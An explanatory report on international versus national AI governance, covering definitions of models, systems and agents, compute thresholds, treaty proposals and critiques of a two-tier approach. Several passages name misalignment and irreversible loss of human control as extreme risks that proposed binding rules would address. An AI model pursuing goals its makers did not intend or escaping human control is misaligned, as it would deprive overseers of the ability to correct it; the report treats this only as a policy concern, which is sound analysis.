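# National Law for Narrow AI, International Rules for Advanced Models? Governance Gaps and the Problem of Definition

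## What narrow, general-purpose and advanced AI mean

AI governance is the laws, standards, agreements and company practices that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. One open question is whether states should write the rules individually or together. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of AI.

Suppose a firm buys software to rank job applicants, and the firm, the applicants and the vendor are all in one country. If the software ranks women below equally qualified men, that country's parliament can forbid the practice and its courts can award damages. Now suppose a company trains a model that can write code, answer chemistry questions and draft contracts, and offers it to people in nearly every country. A government elsewhere can regulate what its own residents do with the model, but it has far less say over how the company trained and tested it before release, or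 what a user in a third country does with it.

Many proposals generalise from this contrast. They would leave narrow AI (systems built for one task or domain) to national law and put the most capable general-purpose models under binding international rules. This two-tier view requires a line between the tiers, and much of the dispute is about where to draw it. Models above the line are often called "advanced AI models".

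People use these models much more in some countries than in others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. A country with few users can still be harmed by users elsewhere, for instance if they attack its computer networks.

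### Models, systems and agents

A rule about AI has to apply to something, which may be a model, a system or an agent. A model is the product of training and consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the architecture that determines how a computer applies them to an input. GPT-5 is a model. A system combines one or more models with other components to make a usable product. ChatGPT, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An agent is a system that plans, uses tools such as a web browser, and pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight.

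Different companies often supply the different layers. Suppose the vendor of the hiring software built this narrow product on a general-purpose model from a developer abroad. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), when one firm builds an agent on another firm's model, EU law regulates the model and the agent separately and gives their providers different duties. An international rule on models alone would cover the foreign developer if its model was above the rule's threshold, but would leave the vendor and the employer to national law.

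*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes several disputes in which courts and regulators have already had to choose between the layers. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that its capacity for sexual content came from that model. The court looked at what the developers had done themselves, including changing the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) and configuring the safety limits.

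Italy had the opposite problem in 2023. Its data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly over the use of personal data in training. The restriction applied to the service, but the underlying model had already been trained on the disputed data. OpenAI restored the service after adding transparency and user-rights measures, but did not say publicly whether it had removed personal data used in earlier training.

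In a third dispute, jurisdictions treated the facial-recognition company Clearview AI differently. A settlement in the United States restricted access to the company's database of faceprints but did not restrict its algorithm. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the faceprints themselves as biometric data under their privacy laws. Clearview's product does one task, so disputes about layers also arise with narrow AI.

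The definition of an AI agent is the least settled of these. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, reports that agentic AI had no clear legal definition at the end of 2025. Singapore's governance framework offers a working definition, systems that plan across multiple steps towards an objective "using AI agents", but this leaves "agent" undefined. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's main criteria for regulation, a system's intended use and a model's estimated capability, do not suit agents at all, because rules aimed only at a technical artifact do not address the organisations and surroundings in which it operates. Even if only part of that argument is right, agents pose a problem for treaty drafters, because someone may give a model tools and a goal that the developer's pre-release tests never covered.

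### Many definitions of "system", few of "model"

Sun and colleagues also surveyed how existing texts define "AI model" and "AI system". They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of either term or a synonym. Removing duplicates and papers about single fields such as medicine left 896 papers, and they kept 37 after screening. Separately, they read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents published up to October 2025, including key texts from the EU, the United States and China. The two searches yielded 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

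The ratio is rough because the totals count a definition twice if both searches found it, many entries copy or paraphrase an older text, and the academic search covered only English. The content of the model definitions is more informative than their number. They often describe a model only as part of a system, or define a subtype, such as the EU's general-purpose AI model, without defining the base term.

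Most official definitions come from a short chain of sources. It starts with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI and runs through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, to international technical standards, American government guidance and the EU's AI Act. In the OECD's 2019 text, a model represented a system's environment, somewhat as a map does. By 2024 the OECD was describing the model as the core component that draws inferences, though the same document kept older senses too. Sun and colleagues think the map sense fits large language models poorly, because these are not obviously models of anything and they carry out tasks and make decisions themselves.

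Their proposed definition for AI based on neural networks counts only the trained parameters and architecture as the model. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects these parts. The model therefore includes a small trained add-on that adjusts its parameters, but not a system prompt or a database that it consults while running. Safety filters on inputs and outputs mostly belong to the system, though the definition leaves it unclear where filters that themselves contain trained parameters belong.

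Whether a safeguard counts as part of the model or the system matters for any instrument that refers to "advanced AI models". If the filter that blocks weapons instructions belongs to the system, an evaluation of the model alone tests something that most of the public never uses, while an evaluation of the product reveals little about what someone who stole the weights would have. Companies' labels do not settle whether they mean the model or the system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, while Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filtering in the product. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that a researcher who uploads a model to certain repositories might turn it into a system under EU law, even without any technical change.

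The proposal leaves some questions open, including whether the tools available to an agent form part of the system.

### How many tasks, and how well

The phrase "advanced AI" tends to conflate generality, the number of kinds of task a model can do, with capability, how well it does them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also separates the two in defining artificial general intelligence, calling them versatility and proficiency. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines narrow AI as AI that does one task or a few very similar ones, and general-purpose AI as AI that does a variety of tasks. Neither entry sets a standard of performance, so a chess program that beats every human still counts as narrow, and a mediocre chatbot counts as general-purpose.

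Morris and colleagues arranged performance and generality in a grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise its performance levels: "competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than all humans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a virtuoso narrow system. General systems from around 2024 had not yet reached "competent" across most tasks.

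The grid has several levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels of generality, which rise with the range of tasks an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a "broad" column between narrow and general. If generality comes in degrees, the legal line between narrow and general AI is a choice, and states could reasonably draw it in different places.

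Four familiar kinds of AI fall at different points on the two scales:

| Example | Generality | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | One task | Good at that task, useless outside it |
| Protein-structure model | One scientific domain | Better than any human within it |
| Small chat model | Many kinds of text task | Modest on most of them |
| Leading general-purpose model of 2026 | Many kinds of task in text, code, images and computer use | Expert level on many standard tests, with lapses on some simple tasks |

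Sources disagree about the second row. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, as superhuman narrow AI, alongside chess programs. Bengio and colleagues class its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this kind to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. Yet their glossary also describes AI tools for biology and chemistry as specialised models. The versions differ, but the disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as a separate task. A biologist would separate predicting a structure from designing a peptide, while a legislator may see both as protein science. Narrow AI, as defined here, can cover a whole domain, so AlphaFold counts as narrow, but a treaty would have to make this explicit.

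The table also shows that a model can be both "narrow" and "advanced", because generality and capability are separate properties. The small chat model is general but weak, while the protein model is narrow but very strong. If a model of that kind could help someone design a toxin, it would be dangerous despite being narrow. *AI Agents Under EU Law* makes the same distinction in legal terms, noting that a general-purpose model need not be at the frontier of capability and that a frontier model could in principle be too narrow to count as general-purpose.

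### Foundation, general-purpose, frontier and advanced

Lawmakers have had too many terms to choose from when naming the AI systems that worry them. Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 101 definitions of 69 terms and sorts them into four families, according to whether they describe the form of the AI, the technical route to it, its effect on society or its critical capabilities. Many of the newer terms arrived with the success of large language models, and writers often use them interchangeably even though they refer to different things.

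The term "foundation model", coined in 2021, describes how a model is built. A developer trains it on broad data at large scale, and others adapt it to many uses. "General-purpose", a central term in the EU's AI Act, describes the range of tasks a model can perform, including tasks that nobody specifically trained it to do. Neither term implies that the model is especially good at anything.

The term "frontier AI" was central to the AI safety summit that the United Kingdom hosted in 2023, and Maas found three ways of defining it. Some definitions use the amount of computing power used to train a model. Others compare a model with the best models in existence, so it drops out of the category as better ones appear, even though its capabilities have not changed. Maas warns that a law written this way could leave harmful capabilities unregulated once they are no longer new. The remaining definitions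 name particular dangerous capabilities. These definitions do not change as the field advances, but they need tests that can detect those capabilities, ideally before release.

"Advanced AI" is an even looser term. One definition in Maas's collection covers systems substantially more capable and dangerous than existing ones, whether or not they are general-purpose. Another covers only systems that are both highly capable and general-purpose. A future protein-design model could meet only the first definition.

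Maas thinks the most promising approach for regulators is to define advanced AI by its critical capabilities, though he adds that many of these definitions need much more precision. The choice of word also matters after a law passes, because courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms in their ordinary sense, which may differ from what specialists meant by "advanced" or "frontier". His clearest precedent is the Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s, which sought to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a bombardment system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. The drafters had used a proxy for what they feared, and the ban did not cover the new system. A definition of advanced AI that rests on a proxy could fail in the same way.

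### Compute, treaties and governance gaps

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. Training compute also excludes the operations needed to run the finished model each time someone uses it.

Transboundary harm originates in one state and falls in another, such as pollution that a river carries across a border. A harm can occur in many countries without being transboundary. If employers in twenty countries each use a biased hiring tool on local applicants, each state has a similar domestic problem that it can act on. By contrast, the harm is transboundary when someone in one state uses a model to disable a power grid in another, and the injured state may have no authority over the user or the developer.

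A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, generally only on the states that consent to it. Soft law covers declarations, principles and voluntary commitments that do not legally bind states, but it can still shape binding rules. For example, although the OECD's 2019 AI principles were non-binding, Sun and colleagues trace how the OECD's definition of an AI system later passed almost unchanged into the EU's AI Act. The OECD had deliberately left liability out of that definition, but the Act has to use it to decide who owes which duty.

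A governance gap exists when no rule covers a risk, or when the existing rule omits the states that matter or cannot be checked or enforced. A country with no law on automated hiring has the simplest kind of gap, which its own parliament can close. A treaty on advanced models would leave a gap, however strict its text, if the main developers' home states had not joined. It would also leave a gap if every state had joined but it gave no one the means to verify what happens inside a company's data centres. The lack of a treaty is not necessarily a gap, because national laws may together cover the risk.

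## The case for national law on narrow AI and international rules on advanced models

In *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Maas (2024) divided AI governance into three clusters. Conventional AI governance deals with the effects of narrow systems, which vary by field. Military AI governance deals with how the adoption of AI by armed forces affects international security. Advanced AI governance deals with risks to whole societies from increasingly capable systems. These risks can come from misuse, systemic effects or misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

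He also sorted problems by how much cooperation they need. National or local governments could handle some adequately. Many others would benefit from coordination, because common standards reduce legal uncertainty for companies and make it harder for them to seek out the weakest rules. Some, including the most extreme risks of advanced systems, may require outright cooperation between states.

The two-tier view combines these classifications, matching narrow AI with national law and advanced AI with international cooperation. Maas did not match them so neatly, since his list of efforts on conventional AI includes international ones, such as the OECD's principles and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics. His advanced cluster also contains more than general-purpose models. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, defines advanced AI to include "paradigm-shifting" narrow systems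 that outperform people at specific tasks, such as AlphaFold. Most others who hold the two-tier view have general-purpose models in mind.

### Who pays for caution and who benefits

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the economic argument for international rules. The group, which included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, defined advanced AI systems as "highly capable and general purpose". They accepted that governments and companies have domestic work to do on matters such as bias, privacy and security, but argued that the dangerous capabilities of these systems create "global externalities". An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it.

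A model that speeds up drug discovery may also help someone reinvent a dangerous chemical, and a model that scans code for faults may help attackers as well as defenders. Since people can use such models from almost anywhere, Ho and colleagues thought national regulation might fail to manage the risk even in the country that imposes it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) puts more weight on how easily models spread. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but running one takes far less, which means many firms and states could use a trained model if they got hold of it. A thief could copy the model exactly onto an ordinary storage device. Trager and colleagues also feared two races to the bottom, in which firms under competitive pressure spend too little on safety and states relax their rules to give their own firms an edge.

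If a parliament bans biased hiring software, a form of narrow AI, local employers bear some cost and local applicants benefit, whatever other countries decide.

With an advanced model, the developer and its home country bear most of the burden of caution, such as months of testing or lost sales, while many of the people it protects live in other countries.

Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs a state 10 and averts an expected loss of 60 (the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability). A government that counts only its own residents' losses will take the precaution if 55 of the 60 would fall at home, because the state gains 45. If only 6 would fall at home, the government will skip it, because the state would lose 4, even though the world as a whole would gain 50.

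Now suppose a second developer state has an equally capable model, and an attacker could use either model. If only one state takes the precaution, the attacker uses the other state's model and the expected loss stays at 60. The laxest developer state therefore sets the level of risk for everyone. Both states must take the precaution to avert the loss, at a total cost of 20.

| Illustrative case | Cost to each state that acts | Loss averted in that state | Net result for that state | Net result for the world |
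|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, harm mostly at home | 10 | 55 | +45 | +50 |
| One developer state, harm mostly abroad | 10 | 6 | −4 | +50 |
| Two developer states, only one acts | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Two developer states, both act | 10 | 6 | −4 | +40 |

The argument is weaker for a lone developer state that is large and rich. Such a state would act out of self-interest if more than a sixth of the loss (10 out of 60) fell at home, and it might well bear that much of a global catastrophe. The presence of a second developer then matters more, because even a state that expected to suffer 55 of the 60 would gain nothing by acting alone while attackers could turn to its rival's model.

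Competition makes acting alone even less attractive. Suppose a precaution costs a state 10, and acting alone also loses it customers worth 5 to its rival. The total cost is then 15 if it acts alone and 10 if both states act, so a common rule removes the extra 5. Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of AI regulation already cited national competitiveness, and they expected this pressure to grow as AI improved.

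The problem would be harder if more states developed advanced models, because any of them could be lax. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. If that trend continues, more states will have to agree the longer they wait.

Whether a treaty between the two developer states would be enough depends on how the harm arises. Suppose each model causes separate damage, with an expected loss of 60, of which each developer state bears 6. Joint precautions then save each state 12 at a cost of 10. Neither would act alone, because that would save it only 6, but both gain from a deal. If an attacker needs only one of the models, as in the table, joint precautions save each developer state only 6, so the deal leaves each 4 worse off. The remaining 48 of the averted loss would have fallen on countries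 that have no such model. Those countries would have to offer the developer states something, or threaten them, to get the deal made.

### What the international tier would contain

Trager and colleagues proposed using market access for this purpose. An International AI Organization would certify that a state's regulation met agreed minimum standards. It would leave the supervision of companies to national regulators, so governments should worry less about foreigners learning their firms' secrets. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might also withhold specialised chips from those jurisdictions. Enforcing these bans could be a condition of certification.

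In the illustration, if refusing the precaution would lose a developer state trade worth 5, it would do better to comply, as long as the other developer state complied too. This threat would not persuade it to act alone, because it would then pay 10 without averting any harm.

The standards would cover only part of AI policy. Trager and colleagues pointed out that the EU, the United States and China differ over privacy, and thought national policy should reflect such differences in values. They focused on threats to public safety, where states have more in common, and on frontier AI, which they defined as broadly useful models capable enough to pose such threats. They left out AI that states build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work, because they expected agreement there to come more slowly.

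However, Trager and colleagues also said the scheme could later extend to other harms, even algorithmic bias, if states came to agree about them. The boundary they draw for international regulation therefore depends partly on what states can agree on, whereas the externality argument alone would limit such regulation to harm that crosses borders.

Ho and colleagues were more tentative about institutions. They described an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance, but they doubted that it could easily keep its standards up to date or give states enough reason to join.

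Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) accepted in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* that local or national governments can manage many AI issues, but not those with substantial cross-border effects. Their paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, concentrated on the use of AI to create weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems.

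A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on aims, principles and procedures, then negotiate specific commitments in separate agreements called protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with a protocol on public safety that sorts AI models and systems into four tiers, according to the likelihood and severity of global harm:

| Assessed risk to global public safety | Rule |
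|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions; each government regulates as it likes |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities may grant under common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safeguards exist |

Countries keep discretion over the lowest tier, although common rules on liability might still apply there. The tiers are not defined by generality, so a narrow tool for designing pathogens could need a licence while a weak general-purpose chatbot did not.

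How much AI would fall under international rules depends on how the technology develops. Cass-Beggs and colleagues described two extremes. If capabilities advance slowly and control techniques improve, national governments could handle most systems, and international rules would cover little more than the security of the most powerful models and the open release of dangerous ones. If capabilities advance quickly and nobody finds a reliable way to control the systems, many of the most advanced ones would move to the joint laboratory, and even the laboratory would not train the most powerful ones.

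The weak point is risk assessment, on which every tier depends. Cass-Beggs and colleagues conceded that the methods were at an early stage and recommended that regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate. For comparison, they noted that nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Regulators had no method for AI models comparable to the one used to calculate that figure for reactors.

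Villalobos and Maas also think a framework convention may be the most workable kind of treaty for AI, but only if it includes some obligations from the start. They warn that many framework conventions have achieved little, and they favour a hybrid with a wide scope and specific, enforceable duties where states already agree.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a simpler boundary, a compute threshold above which development would require rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its governance practices. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

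### Stauffacher's three layers

Stauffacher (2026) gives the most explicit recent version of the two-tier view in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva in July. He starts from the trend towards "sovereign AI", in which states build their own data centres, train their own models and write their own rules. Many observers fear that this trend will make international coordination harder. Stauffacher attributes the difficulty more to attempts to govern "AI" as a whole, when national systems conflict at only a few points.

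Stauffacher's model is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. "The world did not harmonize finance," he writes. States kept their own supervisors and their own rules for most banks, but agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. They identify these banks by size and other signs of importance, and require them to hold extra capital, accept tighter supervision and plan for their own failure.

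For AI, Stauffacher proposes a narrow core of binding rules, voluntary technical cooperation, and national discretion over everything else. The binding rules would cover the loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. He argues that a state gives up little by accepting them, because no country's development depends on outcomes that would endanger every country.

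Only the most powerful systems would fall under the core. Stauffacher suggests a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP of training compute, paired with demonstrated capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so his threshold would be ten to a hundred times higher. A 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, used 10^26 FLOP as a reporting threshold. Stauffacher deliberately leaves narrow AI and other general-purpose models to the other two layers.

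The two ends of the formula's compute range differ by a factor of ten, so a treaty would have to settle on a number. The capability condition is harder to draft. Read literally, it would cover the first model with a dangerous new capability but might not cover a rival's model that matched it a few months later, because the state of the art would have moved. That would conflict with Stauffacher's own principle that "safety rules should follow what systems can do, not who built them". He provides for regular review by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, since a fixed compute figure becomes a weaker guide to capability as training methods improve.

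Most of the practical work against fragmentation would happen in the voluntary layer, where governments and developers would share methods for testing models, formats for reporting incidents and standards for documenting models. States might also recognise one another's safety assessments. Stauffacher expects them to take part because incompatible rules are expensive. He would start this work at once, through the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and the network of national AI safety institutes.

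States would keep full discretion over deployment, content, data, procurement and industrial strategy. Stauffacher compares the resulting variety to federalism, because governments could learn from one another's results. This discretion would apply to every kind of AI, so a government could decide for itself whether schools or courts may use even the most advanced model. The binding core would cover only extreme risks. Stauffacher therefore divides governance by type of risk at least as much as by type of system, which makes his proposal easier to defend than a simple split between narrow and general-purpose AI.

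### Access as the price of consent

A treaty of this kind would require most countries to accept limits on a technology that a few countries control. Stauffacher believes most will refuse if the leading states seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He would therefore combine obligations on risk and commitments on access in a single bargain.

The precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which combined restrictions with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher also takes it as a warning, because many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers broke that promise. Access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early".

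He suggests three forms of help. Countries could adapt existing open models to their own languages, laws and health systems, which costs far less than training a frontier model. Neighbouring countries could pool money for computing facilities, as European states did for physics at CERN. Development banks could fund open models that any country may use, such as Apertus, whose Swiss developers published its weights, data and training methods.

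Access and safety can conflict. Ho and colleagues had already warned that the potential for misuse could limit how widely an international body can distribute cutting-edge AI. Stauffacher's high threshold eases this conflict as long as the shared models stay below it. If an open-weight model crossed the threshold, the treaty would need to specify which commitment took priority.

In the illustration, the states with frontier developers are the ones that lose by being careful, but Stauffacher's bargain gives access mainly to countries without such developers. Those countries' consent still has value, since one outside the treaty could host a lax developer later, and broad membership would make the rules more legitimate. But Stauffacher asks for "restraint from those with the greatest capabilities" while offering them little in return, and access for other countries gives the United States or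 China no direct reason to accept limits on its own companies.

### The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), a companion proposal from Strategic Foresight Group that relies more on pressure, calls for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would leave most AI regulation to states. The think tank launched the report in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with ICT4Peace and two other organisations. Stauffacher took his list of extreme risks from this work, so the similarity between the proposals is not independent support for either.

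The report identifies four extreme risks: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control. Stauffacher's binding core omits manipulation. This makes agreement easier, because governments disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and rules on manipulation could easily become rules on speech. But an influence campaign can cross borders as readily as a cyberattack, so the externality argument gives no obvious reason to leave manipulation out. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes the purpose of the Compact's minimum safeguards more narrowly, as preventing AI from enabling weapons of mass destruction or irreversibly escaping human control.

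Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), a commentary on the report, describes the Compact's five parts:

- an international accord that defines unacceptable uses
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing extreme risks
- an exchange for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities
- a multilateral insurance facility, whose insurers would demand strict safety standards before covering high-risk systems
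- a "two-key" rule for the most dangerous scientific models, under which both the developer and an independent body must approve a release

The Compact looks less demanding than the treaty that Cass-Beggs and colleagues want. ICT4Peace reported that Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), called it "a rather light form of regulation" at the launch. Sundeep Waslekar, president of Strategic Foresight Group, told the same meeting that countries could agree on 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as the threshold for high-risk models. GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) adds that the group would combine this range with demonstrated capability, as Stauffacher does.

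Strategic Foresight Group also proposes a way to influence the states where developers are based. It argues that rules on developers depend too heavily on these few states, and that models reach other markets through online services and open weights. Importing countries could therefore set their own conditions through procurement rules, certification and compulsory insurance, which the group calls "demand-side governance". Like the import bans proposed by Trager and colleagues, this would give countries that bear much of the harm a way to make carelessness expensive. It would work less well against open-weight models, which people can copy without the developer's help.

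The report's title refers to its claim that states are already converging on such safeguards. The GCSP article cites texts in South Korea and China, and a draft American bill, that use or would use a reference point near 10^26 FLOP. This similarity makes a common threshold look more achievable, but it also complicates the externality argument, which predicts that states acting separately will do too little. The argument is still consistent with these national measures if they are weak, or if governments adopted them mainly to protect their own residents.

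### What has to be true

The case for governing narrow AI through national law holds only if most of the harm falls in the country where people use the system. That country must also have power over someone who can prevent the harm, such as the employer who uses hiring software, even when the vendor is abroad. Finally, it must be able to both pass and enforce the rules.

The argument for international rules on advanced models holds only if developer states would bear so little of the harm that they have no reason to be cautious, or rival models are such close substitutes that one state's caution achieves little, or both. The claim about substitutes would be weaker, at least for a while, if one developer had a long lead over its rivals.

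The argument also depends on national law being unable to fill the gap by itself. If one jurisdiction with a large market can make developers take precautions everywhere by setting conditions for access, a treaty adds less. This is a problem for the proposals from Trager and colleagues and from Strategic Foresight Group, because both rely on market power for enforcement, and that power could secure some of the same precautions without a new international body.

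Whether a system falls under national or international rules has to depend on how dangerous it is. If narrow biological tools can cause the same catastrophes as general-purpose models, a treaty that covers only general-purpose models would leave those tools out. A threshold based on training compute would also put some models in the wrong tier if compute is a poor guide to danger.

Finally, the main developer states have to join, and others have to be able to check what they do. Stauffacher acknowledges that his plan assumes AI infrastructure is civilian, stable and identifiable. He sees that assumption weakening as armed forces use commercial data centres and capable models start to run on devices outside those centres.

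## The case against dividing AI this way

Critics of the two-tier view also disagree with one another. Some want international rules for ordinary AI as well as advanced models. Others would leave even the most capable models to national law. Still others accept that the most capable models need international rules, but think only the few states that build such models have to agree on the rules.

### International rules for all AI

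The externality argument supports a treaty when harm crosses a border. Human rights treaties have a different justification. A government that tortures its own citizens may harm nobody abroad, but states still have a treaty against torture because people need protection that does not depend on their own government's goodwill. Advocates of a rights-based treaty apply the same reasoning to AI. If a welfare office stops a family's benefits because of a faulty scoring program, the harm stays within one country, but national law may give the family no remedy because the courts are weak or the government likes what the program does.

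Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took this approach in September 2021, when she called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights until adequate safeguards were in place. Her office's concerns included narrow AI such as facial recognition in public places. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its recommendation on AI ethics later that year. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but had not adopted the recommendation by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The recommendation covers AI in general, as does the Council of Europe's binding 2024 convention, which also starts from human rights.

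Supporters of universal rules add that narrow systems do most of the harm today. This is plausible, since banks, employers and police forces have used them for years, but there is no reliable count, and anyone counting would have to weigh thousands of wrongful refusals against one serious cyberattack. Even if the claim is right, harm can be common and still stay within national borders. The human rights argument is stronger than this one because it does not depend on harm crossing a border.

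Another complaint is about who sets the agenda. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. A government with almost none of this capacity may feel that a treaty covering only the largest models addresses other countries' worries.

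The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference in priorities is real, but it is weak evidence for universal regulation, because a government that wants computing facilities and trained staff does not necessarily want international rules on its hiring software.

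China has made the complaint about unequal power part of its diplomacy. In July 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which described AI as "an international public good". Mahmud (2026) reported in *China proposes global AI body, urges stronger governance of space, emerging technologies* that a government white paper of June 2026 called for a global framework under the UN and a World AI Cooperation Organization. In July Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai with a speech on the same theme, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the new organisation. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI so that countries of the Global South could benefit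 equally.

Another text came from a forum held in October 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city in Hebei province. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted the forum, and the closing document's English title was *Global Governance: Xiong'an Vision*, according to allAfrica's *Réforme des institutions* (2026). People's Daily Online's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026) includes the full Chinese text. The document has ten points, on subjects from trade to outer space, and the seventh is about AI.

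In that point the signatories want the UN to be the core platform for governing AI, with every country taking part equally and effectively. They then call for open-source development "in a responsible manner", sharing of research and technical experience, and wider access to AI technology and services. They turn to risk only after that, asking for attention to technical and ethical dangers, prevention of misuse, and human control of AI at all times. They compare AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

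The Vision does not separate narrow AI from advanced models. It has no threshold, no specific duties for developers and no method of checking anyone's conduct. It was written not by states but by people who describe themselves as representatives of strategic, political, academic and business circles from 97 countries and international organisations. *El Foro de Xiong’an y la nueva gobernanza global que propone China* (2026), published by the Argentine outlet El Destape, points out that the Vision is not a binding treaty and that its importance will depend on what people do with it. The Vision is useful evidence of China's position, because it matches the white paper, but it is very weak evidence that 97 governments want universal rules.

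China's proposals are also more about participation and access than about regulating every system, but some of their supporters go further. In a report on a July 2026 conference, a Fudan University centre listed algorithmic bias and data security among the problems for which national rules alone are increasingly insufficient. Under the two-tier view, those problems fall mainly to national law.

Defenders of the division can reply that a treaty covering all AI tends to contain very little. States disagree about privacy, speech and policing, so a text broad enough for all of them to sign may protect nobody. That disagreement is why Trager and colleagues confined their scheme to public safety. States can split even over a non-binding text. In November 2026, a UN committee adopted a Russian draft on AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась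 принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the Xiong'an forum that he wanted a structure based on general consensus soon, as Mehr News' *China hosts forum to pool wisdom for better future* (2026) reported. Consensus gives weight to objectors as well as to small states.

States have not agreed on a binding treaty for advanced models either, so the reply's narrower agenda has not yet proved easier to negotiate. The division would also let any government that mistreats people with AI call this a national matter.

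The two-tier view therefore depends on most governments having both the means and the will to control ordinary AI on their own. Where governments lack only money and expertise, aid, training and model laws could help without a treaty. Where they lack the will, an international duty gives their citizens something to appeal to, but these governments are also the least likely to accept or obey it.

### National law for all AI

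In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for regulating uses of AI rather than models. Their argument removes much of the reason for a treaty, though treaties were not their main subject.

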